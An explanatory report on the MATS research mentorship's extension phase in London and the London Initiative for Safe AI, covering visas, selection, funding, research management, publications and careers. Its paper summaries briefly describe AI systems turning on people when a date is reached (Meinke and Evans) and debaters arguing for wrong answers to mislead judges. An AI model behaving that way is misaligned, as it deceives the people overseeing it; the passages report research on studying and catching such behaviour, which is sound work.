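# The MATS extension phase in London and the London Initiative for Safe AI

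## What the extension phase is and how it came to London

MATS is a research mentorship programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It pairs early-career researchers, whom it long called scholars and now calls fellows, with senior researchers who mentor them. The programme began in late 2021. By MATS's own count, its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 scholars and 7 mentors. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 scholars and 100 mentors. The programme was first called SERI MATS, short for Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, because the Stanford initiative helped run the early cohorts. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

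Every scholar starts in the main programme, a full-time research phase of roughly 8 to 12 weeks, held mostly in Berkeley, California. Scholars meet their mentor about once a week, write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. Some then apply to continue their projects in the extension phase, which lasted about four months for the 2023 and 2024 cohorts and lasts 6 to 12 months under the 2026 terms.

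For several years the extension took place in London by default. From September 2023, scholars there worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers, small organisations and training programmes. LISA is separate from MATS and was registered as a charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's entry for *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The two organisations are still close, and MATS's staff biographies show that Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith co-founded both. Nearly all the evidence about the extension comes from MATS or LISA.

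MATS gives each main programme a whole number and marks the extension that follows it with ".1", so 4.0 was the main programme of summer 2023 and 4.1 was the extension that began that September. The best-documented extension is 5.1, which ran from April to July 2024. On more recent pages, MATS names cohorts by season instead ("Autumn 2026").

### Why scholars needed more time

The main programme lasts ten weeks, which is short for a research project, and scholars spend a good part of that time deciding what to research. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24 scholars submitted their research plans at the programme's midpoint, leaving about five weeks to carry them out and prepare a talk on the results.

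When MATS later surveyed and interviewed scholars from 5.1, almost all said they had stayed on because they had only begun to build momentum when the main programme ended and were still far from results strong enough to publish. They described the Berkeley phase as a time for getting oriented in the field and starting a project, and the extension as a time for finishing the experiments and writing the paper.

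These answers came from small groups, 16 people in one survey and 18 in a later round, and all of them had chosen the extension, so the surveys missed anyone who felt finished after ten weeks. However, a broader survey that also included scholars who did not continue with MATS had a similar result. Rocket and colleagues found that at the end of the winter 2023–24 main programme, over 60% of scholars still regarded their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

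The extension phase gives scholars time to work with few scheduled commitments. MATS runs fewer events, mentors meet their scholars less often, and scholars may start later than the official date. MATS expects them to turn their projects into a publication, usually their first, while planning their next job. Most 5.1 scholars liked the freedom, but some found the phase isolating after Berkeley, so where they worked and who else worked there mattered a good deal.

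### Why London

Immigration rules explain much of the choice. Many scholars come from outside the United States, and *SERI MATS Program*, the call for the third cohort, listed two options for them. Citizens of certain countries could use the visa waiver, which takes about three days to process and allows a stay of up to 90 days. Others could apply for a B-1 visitor visa, which allows up to 180 days but can take much longer to obtain.

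Neither the 90-day waiver nor a B-1 visa was long enough for the main programme followed by a four-month extension. The main programme of winter 2023–24 ran from 8 January to 15 March, so a scholar on the waiver who attended all of it had about three weeks left. A B-1 visa would have run out too, since 5.1 ended in late July, nearly 200 days after 8 January. MATS found that scholars could get permission to do independent research in the UK for up to six months, which was long enough for the extension. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the team that founded LISA, also named the UK's more favourable immigration requirements as a particular reason why MATS cohorts came to London.

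Visa rules explain the move out of the United States better than they explain the choice of London, where the people already in the city mattered more. Fox and colleagues called London the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI laboratories had offices, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They were asking for support for a London office, but their list is easy to check. Some mentors also lived in time zones closer to Britain's than to California's, so their scholars could have more contact with them from London. Rocket and colleagues also saw a benefit in using both cities, because scholars who spent one phase in each could meet researchers in both.

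Almost half of the MATS 5.1 scholars worked remotely instead of in London. The two main reasons they gave were visa trouble and personal circumstances.

The visa argument has since weakened. A six-month visit is just long enough for the shortest extension now offered, and too short for a twelve-month one. MATS also now provides J-1 (exchange visitor) visas to people who come to the United States, but tells those who choose the London office that visa support is not available there. London remains the fallback for scholars who cannot get into the United States, but only if they can get into Britain without MATS's help.

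### The cohorts, from 3.1 onwards

In October 2022, before LISA existed, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to Conjecture, an AI alignment company, to provide London office space for scholars who had started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* does not specify which cohort they belonged to, but the date suggests the summer 2022 cohort.

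The first London extension whose number is certain is 3.1. It followed the main programme of winter 2022–23, which had 58 scholars according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. The call for that cohort had offered two-month extensions in Berkeley or London, and Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a second grant to Conjecture, in April 2023, for a London extension of the third cohort. Callum McDougall of ARENA, a training course for alignment research engineers, recalled in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the second ARENA course shared offices with 3.1 scholars. The *ARENA 2.0 Impact Report* dates that course to 22 May to 30 June. So 3.1 scholars were working in London in the late spring or early summer of 2023, some months before LISA opened.

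| Extension | Main programme before it | Dates | Length | Scholars | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Winter 2022–23 | Spring 2023 | 2 months offered | – | London, before LISA opened |
| 4.1 | Summer 2023 | 18 Sep 2023 – 1 Jan 2024 | About 4 months | 25 or 26 | 16 at LISA, 2 in Berkeley, 7 remote |
| 5.1 | Winter 2023–24 | 1 Apr – late July 2024 | About 4 months | 36 | 45% or 56% at LISA, 11% in Berkeley, the rest remote |
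| 6.1 | Summer 2024 | – | 4 months | – | – |
| 7.1 (as planned) | Winter 2024–25 | 14 Apr – 2 Aug 2025 | 4 months | – | London by default |
| After summer 2025 | Summer 2025 | From about Sep 2025 | 6–12 months | – | Berkeley, London or remote |
| After autumn 2026 (as planned) | Autumn 2026 | From Dec 2026 | 6 months, with a possible further 6 | – | Mainly the London and Berkeley offices |

The 4.1 extension was the first at LISA and began the month the office opened. Sixteen scholars worked there, two at FAR Labs (a shared office in Berkeley) and seven remotely. Henry Sleight, then the only MATS employee in London, wrote in LISA's collection of testimonials that 4.1 "would not have been possible without LISA". Taken literally, this is doubtful, because 3.1 had run in London without LISA. But with only one employee in the city, MATS plainly needed somebody else to run the office.

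Sixteen, two and seven add up to 25, the total MATS gave while 4.1 was under way. A year later, when comparing that cohort with the next, MATS gave the total as 26. A late arrival would explain the difference, though that is a guess.

The disagreement over 5.1 is larger. Rocket and colleagues, writing during the phase, placed 56% of the 36 scholars at LISA, 11% at FAR Labs and the remainder elsewhere, or 20, 4 and 12 people. After the phase ended, MATS reported 45% at LISA, 11% at FAR Labs and 45% remote (101% because of rounding), or 16, 4 and 16 people. The difference is four scholars, who may have signed up for London and then worked from somewhere else. The later count is the better guide to what happened, and it shows as many scholars working remotely as at LISA, so London did not have a majority.

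Even the lower figure overstates how full the desks were. Of the scholars who had signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly, 25% came less often and 17% came rarely or never. These percentages are consistent with a survey of twelve people. MATS's accounts also give different official end dates for 5.1, from 19 to 26 July, but the difference matters little because scholars could choose when to start.

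After 5.1, the record consists mostly of calls for applications, which describe plans but report few outcomes. In September 2024, *Apply to MATS 7.0!* (Kidd, 2024) still described a four-month extension, in London by default. A call for the summer 2025 cohort, dated 31 March 2025, offered an extension of 6 to 12 months and listed London alongside Berkeley as a place where the programme operates (MATS, 2025). London thus began hosting the first phase as well as the second at about the same time as the extension became longer.

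An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, covering the winter 2026 cohort, however, mentions extensions of 4 to 6 months. The wording closely follows the 2022 call, with the number changed, and the same answer still refers to the summer 2025 programme, so MATS had probably not finished updating the text.

The missing headcounts are a bigger gap. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 scholars for the main programme, which has grown from the cohorts of about 60 that supplied scholars to 4.1 and 5.1. It gives no number for the extension, so it is unclear how many went on to London.

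### The terms in 2026

Under the terms in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, scholars who have shown strong research potential in the main programme may apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which typically begins about two weeks after the main programme ends. Elsewhere, MATS says that accepted scholars get six months by default and can apply later for six more. Scholars may work in Berkeley, in London, which used to be the default, or remotely. MATS encourages them to choose one of its hubs, which also include Washington, D.C., and asks those who want to work remotely to get their mentor's endorsement.

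MATS scheduled the autumn 2026 main programme for 28 September to 4 December, so the next extension starts in the second half of December. This was the first autumn cohort, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes it as part of a move from two programmes a year to three. As a result, extensions now overlap with the next main programme. The winter 2027 main programme is due to run from 19 January to 10 April in Berkeley and London, and any scholar who starts a six-month extension in December will still be working when it ends.

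## How scholars are selected and funded

In 2023 and 2024, a scholar who wanted to stay on generally had to convince both MATS and an outside funder. MATS offered continued support and helped arrange an office, but the scholar had to find the money. MATS dropped the outside funding requirement in 2025 and now arranges the funding itself.

### From research plan to decision

Scholars who arrived in Berkeley in January 2024 and hoped to join the 5.1 extension handed in a research plan halfway through the main programme. One of ten MATS alumni marked each plan out of 100. According to Rocket and colleagues, 20 points were for the threat model (an account of how AI might cause harm), 40 for the theory of change (how the research would reduce that harm) and 40 for the planned work. The median score was 76. In summer 2023, seven alumni and one member of staff marked the plans, and the average score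 was 74.

The plan's grade was one of three official criteria, but it probably counted least. Rocket and colleagues write that grades informed decisions only "occasionally". In summer 2023, some scholars neglected the plan because they already had funding and doubted that the grade would matter. Some mentors also told their scholars to work on their research instead.

The mentor's endorsement carried more weight. In its FAQ for the summer 2024 programme, MATS told scholars that its executive, and probably funders, would ask mentors for an endorsement and usually defer to them. Mentors tended to be generous, giving an average of 8.1 out of 10 when MATS asked them halfway through the winter programme how strongly each scholar deserved further support. Withholding an endorsement could stop a scholar whose project had gone badly, but endorsements probably did little to separate the others. MATS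 also found that scholars sometimes hid problems from their mentors, knowing the mentors would judge them.

Scholars applied for grants to fund the extension, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small grants to individuals working on AI risk, or from Open Philanthropy. Their research plans already contained much of the writing they needed, because MATS had designed the plan around the LTFF's application form. Thomas Larsen, who made grants for the LTFF, ran a workshop for scholars on how the fund made decisions and how much money it had. Forty-two scholars applied to the LTFF and 30 received grants. Another five had arrived at MATS with grants they could use for the extension.

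The MATS executive made the final decisions. It accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for the extension, and two were still waiting when Rocket and colleagues wrote.

The funder's decision probably determined whether most applicants entered the extension. MATS's *Program Overview* for 2024 said that scholars with LTFF money would continue into it once their mentors had approved. The 30 LTFF grantees and the five scholars with earlier grants also make 35 funded scholars, almost exactly the number accepted, though the published figures don't show whether these were the same people. The LTFF count may be slightly low, because MATS calls 42 applicants 76% of the cohort, which fits the 55 or so scholars who answered its final survey better than the full 63.

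### What an outside grant showed

MATS wanted scholars to have outside grants partly because the research needed funding, and partly because a grant meant that someone outside MATS had judged it. An outside judgment is useful because a mentor may hope to see a project finished, and MATS has an interest in the success of people it chose. A fund with hundreds of other applications has less reason to be lenient, and the LTFF turned down 12 of the 42 scholars who applied.

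The fund's judgement was less independent than this suggests, though. Many scholars had adapted their proposals from a plan MATS required, after feedback from MATS alumni and workshops on grant writing. At the start of the winter programme, 69% of scholars lacked confidence in their ability to submit a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. The coaching helped the scholars, but it made their proposals slightly less informative about them. The funder was also likely to consult the same mentor as MATS, so a mentor who overrated a scholar could mislead both.

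The LTFF also used MATS as a benchmark. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024 that its managers assessed a Stanford master's student by comparing him with marginal MATS graduates, with the caveat that he might have less mentorship relevant to alignment than scholars on the MATS extension. Over those 11 months, the fund approved 23.7% of the applications that it did not reject at first sight, compared with 71% for the winter MATS scholars.

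The scholars may have been much better than the average applicant, since MATS had admitted only 15% of the 429 people who applied for that cohort. But if the fund's managers counted admission to MATS in a scholar's favor, their funding decisions were not fully independent evidence that MATS had chosen well.

A rejection could also have little to do with the scholar. Zhang and colleagues explain that the LTFF raised its bar for funding several times as money ran short, and that the bar peaked around September 2023, the month 4.1 began. By the time they wrote, it had returned to about its early 2023 level, so a proposal that failed in September might have passed the following spring. The fund had also become somewhat stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because it thought other funders now supported the field better. The field featured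 in 37% of the winter cohort's talks.

More scholars named funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the winter programme than at the start, whereas the number fell during the summer 2023 programme. Rocket and colleagues suggest that fewer mentors hired their scholars straight after the winter programme. They add that scholars had just received a stipend when they answered the first survey, so they were less worried about money. The timing of grants may also have contributed. The LTFF dates several of its extension awards to April 2024, the month 5.1 started, so some scholars probably finished the main programme without knowing whether they could afford to continue.

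Over the same ten weeks, grant writing became the least common obstacle. If scholars knew how to apply and still worried about funding, meeting the requirement depended partly on how much money funders had. So although a grant was fair evidence that a project was worth continuing, failing to get one was weak evidence against the project.

### Who paid for what in 5.1

The LTFF's awards varied in size and length. Zhang and colleagues list four grants of four months each for MATS extension work in March and April 2024, ranging from $15,075 for Abhay Sheshadri to $34,100 for Arjun Panickssery. Yoav Tzfati received $62,150 to continue a MATS project for four months. Other grants were shorter or longer than the extension phase, with Garrett Baker's covering three months and Danielle Ensign's covering six.

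Scholars asked for different things, and the fund's list rarely separates living costs from computing, so these sums can't be read as salaries. The stipend in Berkeley that winter was $4,800 a month, paid by AI Safety Support, a separate organisation, while MATS provided housing and an office. Four months at that rate comes to $19,200, so the smallest of these grants was worth less per month.

Scholars in London also had to pay for their desks. Funders paid scholars individually, so LISA invoiced each scholar instead of sending MATS a single bill. MATS later acknowledged that this made extra administrative work for everyone involved. An earlier London extension had avoided the problem because Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to Conjecture, worth $457,380, covered the whole group.

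Scholars who worked elsewhere could not usually expect MATS to pay for an office, although some got access to shared spaces such as FAR Labs. MATS itself mostly provided 5.1 with staff, the events they organised and a continued link to mentors.

MATS planned to divide costs in much the same way for the next cohort. According to its FAQ for summer 2024, anyone interested in the extension had to apply for a grant midway through the main programme, asking for enough to cover housing, daily expenses and office rent. Scholars therefore had to budget for four months of work, possibly in another country, while their projects were still new.

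### The move to a funded extension

MATS changed its criteria for accepting scholars into the extension between September 2024 and March 2025. In its September 2024 call for applications, for the cohort starting in January 2025, MATS still based acceptance largely on mentor endorsement and external funding. In its March 2025 call, for the summer cohort, it listed mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, and no longer mentioned external funding. The first scholars to apply under the new criteria were therefore those whose extension began around September 2025.

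That second call did not specify who would pay. In its call for summer 2026, which closed in January of that year, MATS described the extension as "fully-funded".

At least one funder had already moved away from paying scholars individually. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* records a grant of $709,567, made in October 2024 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research. The money went to AI Safety Support, which also paid the main programme's stipends. This looks like a step towards the present system, but the grant covered a small group, and MATS kept external funding as a criterion in the meantime.

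In its current FAQ, MATS asks for a strong research project and an endorsement from the mentor, and also considers "other supplementary information", which it does not define. The FAQ doesn't mention the double-blind review, so it is unclear whether reviewers still grade plans that way. Blind review keeps a scholar's reputation from influencing the grade, which an open reading by alumni could not guarantee. But it doesn't replace the outside opinion that a grant was meant to supply, and the mentor's endorsement can't be blind.

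Scholars no longer need to bring their own funding. MATS arranges funding for a monthly stipend, housing and computing, and coordinates office space and support staff. Scholars are still accountable for their progress, but the current FAQ does not specify to whom, whereas the older one named their external funders.

MATS has not published the extension's stipend or compute budget. For the winter 2027 main programme, it advertises a stipend of $1,600 a week and a monthly compute budget of up to $8,000 on non-technical tracks and up to $16,000 on technical ones. The extension's amounts could be higher or lower.

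It is also unclear who funds the extension now. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,321,550 for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort, but its description doesn't separate the main programme from the extension, and later cohorts would have needed new funding.

The old route would have become harder to rely on anyway, because the LTFF's managers announced in 2026, in *Closing the LTFF*, that they were shutting the fund. One reason was that some of the grants they most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were legally complicated and took a disproportionate amount of time. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals on a rolling basis, but it has a new team and no record yet of paying for MATS extensions.

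### How many continue

| Main programme | Scholars | Applied to continue | Accepted or continuing | Acceptance rate | Share of cohort continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 (55%) | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 (79%) | 36 | 72% | 57% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | – | 75 | – | 77% |
| "Recent cohorts", as of 2026 | – | – | – | About 80% | About 75% |

The acceptance rate has changed little, from 76% in summer 2023 and 72% the following winter to roughly 80% now, according to MATS. The share of each cohort that continues has risen much more, from 42% to 77% in summer 2025. The 77% figure comes from a recruitment notice in which MATS counted the scholars who were continuing, so it may include a few who later left early.

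Nearly all of the increase in the share of scholars who continue came from more of them applying. In summer 2023, 55% of the cohort applied and 42% continued. If 55% still applied, an acceptance rate of 80% would raise the share continuing only to 44%. Three-quarters of a cohort now continue, which at that acceptance rate means that about 94% apply. This estimate is rough because MATS does not specify which cohorts the acceptance and continuation rates describe.

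Funding from MATS may well explain much of the later rise. Scholars no longer have to win a grant first, and six months of support is more attractive than four months in which they pay their own rent.

The need to find outside money can't explain the first jump, from 55% to 79% of scholars applying, because both cohorts had to find it. Some of the summer 2023 scholars may not have needed the extension, if more mentors were hiring that year, as Rocket and colleagues suggest. The LTFF's high funding bar that September may have put others off. MATS has published nothing on why 27 of the 60 scholars did not apply.

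## Mentors, research managers and the papers they helped produce

Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter 2023–24 main programme, the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Mentors most often shaped the research, and some chose the topic.

Scholars see less of their mentors during the extension and run their own projects. MATS has not published how many hours mentors give in this phase. Scholars from 5.1 advised later cohorts to agree with their mentor beforehand on how much support to expect, and to have a plan for when the mentor was absent. Less supervision partly suits the work, since most scholars arrive with a project under way, but most are also writing their first paper and may need more help with it.

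Some mentors had colleagues at LISA. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, was an early member of the office. Lee Sharkey mentored in three successive cohorts, from winter 2022–23 to winter 2023–24, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) lists his affiliation as Apollo. Jérémy Scheurer became a mentor in winter 2023–24. Marius Hobbhahn gave seminars to the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts but was not listed as a mentor for either. Scheurer and Hobbhahn are also associated with Apollo, although MATS's lists don't include employers.

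The lists don't show where scholars spent the extension either. Sharkey's and Scheurer's scholars may have worked in the same office as Apollo, but they could equally have stayed in Berkeley or gone home.

### Research managers

Until autumn 2023, scholars who needed more help than their mentor gave them could book sessions with Scholar Support, a MATS coaching service that covered planning, productivity, careers and communication. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors. Two scholars with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made it hard to spot a problem they shared.

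MATS tried a different system in London during 4.1. Its programme coordinator there, presumably Henry Sleight, since he was its only employee in the city, worked with Ethan Perez, a mentor from the AI company Anthropic. Perez's scholars each had a mandatory weekly check-in with MATS staff, who asked four questions:

- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Has anything changed in how much computing you use or need?
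- Do you have any feedback for Perez this week?

The research manager condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. Perez told MATS that these reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and that he wished the reports had started sooner.

MATS then made research management the primary form of support in its winter 2023–24 main programme. It expected mentors to benefit from knowing how their scholars were getting on, and scholars from having support staff who understood what their mentors wanted. A few months with one enthusiastic mentor was limited evidence for such a big change.

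On average, scholars rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10, the same score the previous cohort had given the earlier system, Scholar Support. Mentors may have gained more than scholars. Rocket and colleagues found that the median mentor valued research management at $3,000 and the median scholar at $1,000, though they point out that mentors probably have better-paid jobs. Among mentors, 57% said they would probably not have spent the extra time needed to give scholars the same help themselves.

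The new system also gave scholars less privacy. Scholar Support had not shared its conversations with anyone who evaluated scholars, including mentors, but research managers report to mentors if the scholar consents. Scholars who hide problems from their mentors before the extension decisions may therefore hide them from their research managers too. Perez's scholars had already been through that selection, so they may have spoken more freely than scholars in the main programme would.

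For 5.1, MATS offered research management to every scholar by default and increased its London team to two full-time staff. Managers met scholars weekly and helped them prepare papers for conference deadlines, two of which fell in late May, less than two months into the phase. Scholars valued the emotional support, the accountability and the help with setting priorities. Some also got on better with their mentors as a result. MATS found that research management helped scholars more in the extension than in the main programme, largely because they saw less of their mentors.

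Some scholars, especially junior ones who had rarely worked with a manager, were unsure how to use a research manager. Others wanted managers to approach them more often, so that nobody was overlooked. In one case, new scholars were extending a previous scholar's research without knowing about that person. MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

MATS still has research managers, and says they meet most scholars and mentors every week. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a study of the technical and safety features of AI agents in use, thanks MATS research manager Keivan Navaie for organisational help and research support.

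### How much 5.1 scholars published

MATS surveyed the 36 scholars of 5.1 twice. The exit survey got 16 replies, and a follow-up about five months later got 18. Most exit survey respondents had worked at LISA, so it is weak evidence about the scholars who worked remotely. MATS acknowledges that the scholars who replied may not be typical, but says their answers matched what its staff had seen.

About 75% of scholars published their research in some form, such as a conference paper, a blog post or a codebase. It is less clear how many published a peer-reviewed paper. MATS says in the summary of its evaluation that conferences accepted work from 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of all scholars, but in the body it says that 57% of the total cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

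The summary is probably right. No whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 comes to 57%, but eight out of 14 does. If 14 of the 18 people in the follow-up had published something, that would be 78%, which MATS might have described as "around 75%". This is a reconstruction, and MATS may have used other records.

Even 43% would be a good result for people who were mostly writing their first paper. The figure may be too low, because some papers were probably still under review after five months, but it could be too high if scholars who had published were more likely to reply. MATS had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these papers scholars would have finished without the extension. Roughly equal numbers of scholars said they had fallen short of their goals, met them and exceeded them.

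### Which papers came out of the extension

Individual papers are hard to credit to the extension because authors usually thank MATS without naming a phase. LISA has named five papers whose authors, it says, worked mainly from its office. Several of them, including the sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues, appeared in September 2023, the month the office opened, so their authors must have done most of the work before then. They may have moved in afterwards, so LISA's statement can still be true, but it is poor evidence that the office helped produce the papers.

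LISA also says its residents helped develop several lines of research during the MATS extension, including the use of sparse autoencoders and the definition of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in). This claim is more plausible, because research on both continued after September 2023, but harder to check.

### Debate between models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is one of the papers more likely to be connected with 4.1. Perez was the senior author, and MATS paid two of the other authors, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, for part of the project. The paper appeared in February 2024 and relied on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, so the main experiments must date from the second half of 4.1 or soon after. The authors also thank Henry Sleight for comments.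 But they mention neither the extension nor LISA, and Akbir Khan, who led the project, was at University College London.

In the paper, the researchers studied how people could check the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do. They had two copies of a language model argue over three rounds for different answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. The judge could not read it, but a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

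For comparison, the researchers had a single model argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges picked the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% after hearing the single model and 88% after a debate. Language models acting as judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a judge would probably prefer. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. In a debate, persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, whereas nobody contradicted a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer.

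Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool that checked quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Their judges lacked only information, while people overseeing a very capable system might be unable to follow its reasoning at all.

### Statements against examples

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) came out in December 2023, while 4.1 was still running. MATS lists Alexander Meinke among the summer 2023 scholars, and Owain Evans was a mentor in that cohort. Meinke and Evans thank MATS for support throughout the project, and the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, the two usual funders of extension scholars, for part of the funding. This fits an extension project, but by then Meinke gave his affiliation as Apollo Research, so he may have finished the work as an employee there.

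They wanted to know what a model does when statements in its training data conflict with the examples it has learned from. For example, a model might be trained on predictions that AI systems will turn on people in 2028, while every example of its own behaviour is harmless and comes from an earlier year. If someone uses it in 2028, it could follow either the examples or the predictions.

Meinke and Evans tested a much milder conflict. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small language model from Meta, on examples in which an assistant refused questions about medical problems but answered questions about broken objects. They added statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts, none of which appeared in the examples. Then they asked about those body parts and measured how far the statements shifted the model from starting its answer with "Sorry" towards starting with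 "Sure".

The statements had a real but small effect. Over 20 runs, the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" moved by an average of 0.58 in the expected direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans compare this to the chance of answering rising from 1% to 3%, but a shift of 0.58 would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.8%.

In a second experiment, models wrote short profiles of teachers after training on examples in which, say, most European teachers were men. Statements that teachers in a particular European country were mostly women made the models somewhat more likely to describe a woman. Most of the effects remained when the statements avoided the words "male" and "female", so the models were doing more than matching words.

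The effect grew surprisingly little with model size, from 0.31 in a version of GPT-3 with 0.4 billion parameters to 0.52 in one with 175 billion. Meinke and Evans concluded that there was no cause for concern yet, but that researchers should keep monitoring this ability. That was reasonable for the models they tested, the newest of which dated from 2023, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about current models.

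### Sparse autoencoders, and what later work found

The sparse autoencoder paper has had far more influence, with 1,062 citations by MATS's count against 11 for *Tell, don't show*. MATS lists Hoagy Cunningham's paper with the summer 2023 cohort, but the bibliography shows that he and his co-authors consulted Sharkey's earlier report on the method on 10 May 2023, before that cohort began. Scholars from 3.1 were working in London around then, so the earlier extension may have contributed. In the acknowledgements, Cunningham and his co-authors say only that MATS greatly helped him, and that the LTFF and Open Philanthropy supported two of the others.

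The paper addresses a basic difficulty in understanding language models. As a model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers would like each number to stand for one concept, but a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations.

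A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small neural network that rebuilds the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. If x is the list of activations, Cunningham and colleagues compute

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc,

where each row of M is one feature, b is a list of learned offsets, c shows how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

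‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger α therefore makes the description sparser and usually less accurate.

To test whether people could understand the features, the researchers showed GPT-4 passages that activated a feature and asked it to describe what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In the early layers of a small model, Pythia-70M, the new features scored well above those from four other methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

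They also found features that behaved as hoped. One responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. But the dictionary lost a good deal of information. Replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reviews several deeper problems that later researchers found. A general feature can split into narrower ones as the dictionary changes size, and an autoencoder can merge related features because that makes its description sparser. Engels and colleagues showed that models represent some concepts as circles instead of single directions. In 2025, Wu and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods trained on labelled examples.

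Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that sparsity itself can also cause a problem. They built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained autoencoders that could use different numbers of features at once. An autoencoder that could use 11 recovered the true features, but one limited to five blended features that tended to occur together. Training favoured this blending because it gave a lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary, 2.73 against 4.88.

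This casts doubt on a suggestion in the 2023 paper, in which Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy and took it as some evidence that there was no single correct way to break activations into features. If a wrong dictionary can beat the right one on that trade-off, the smooth curve is weak evidence either way.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders on two real language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Performance on a set of over 100 tests peaked at about 200 active features, close to their own measure's estimate. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100, so they may well be mixing concepts. The measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one, and nobody knows the true features of a real model. The artificial data also represented every concept as a single direction, which Engels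 and colleagues had shown is not always accurate.

The 2023 paper's comparison with older methods still stands, because it concerned how well people or models could describe the features. The later work casts more doubt on the hope, which Cunningham and colleagues called ambitious, of listing every feature in a model and so guaranteeing that it won't deceive anyone. Researchers still work on the method, though. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and to strengthen their refusals.

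*Sparse but Wrong* lists MATS as an affiliation for both authors, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had been a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24. The paper appeared in August 2025, the month 7.1 was due to end, but the summer 2025 main programme was also running around then, and the acknowledgements don't specify a phase. MATS included a talk on the paper in an evening of research presentations in London, which 65 people attended. The speakers were past and present scholars, so the talk doesn't show whether the work came from the extension.

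## Careers after the extension and its part in London's research community

By December 2024, about five months after the 5.1 extension ended, 61% of the 18 scholars who answered MATS's follow-up survey were working on AI safety full-time, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% had no job.

| Main activity in December 2024 | Scholars (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
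| Job at an established organisation | 3 |
| Co-founding a safety organisation | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |
| No job | 3 |

MATS gave most of these figures as percentages, in two slightly different lists, but the numbers of people they imply add up to 18. Few of these scholars had found ordinary jobs in the field. Eleven worked full-time on safety, but only four of the 18 had joined or founded an organisation that might have employed them to do so. At least seven of the 11 must therefore have been independent researchers or PhD students. Most scholars who considered independent research had told MATS that they worried about its stability.

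### Hopes of joining a frontier lab

MATS reports that most 5.1 scholars wanted to work at a frontier lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. It found no clear case of a scholar who planned this and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and at least one scholar who had aimed for a lab was unemployed in December. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety.

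Other plans worked out better. Two scholars began or continued a PhD, as they had hoped, and another co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organisation. One joined an existing safety organisation and thought they probably would not have done so without MATS.

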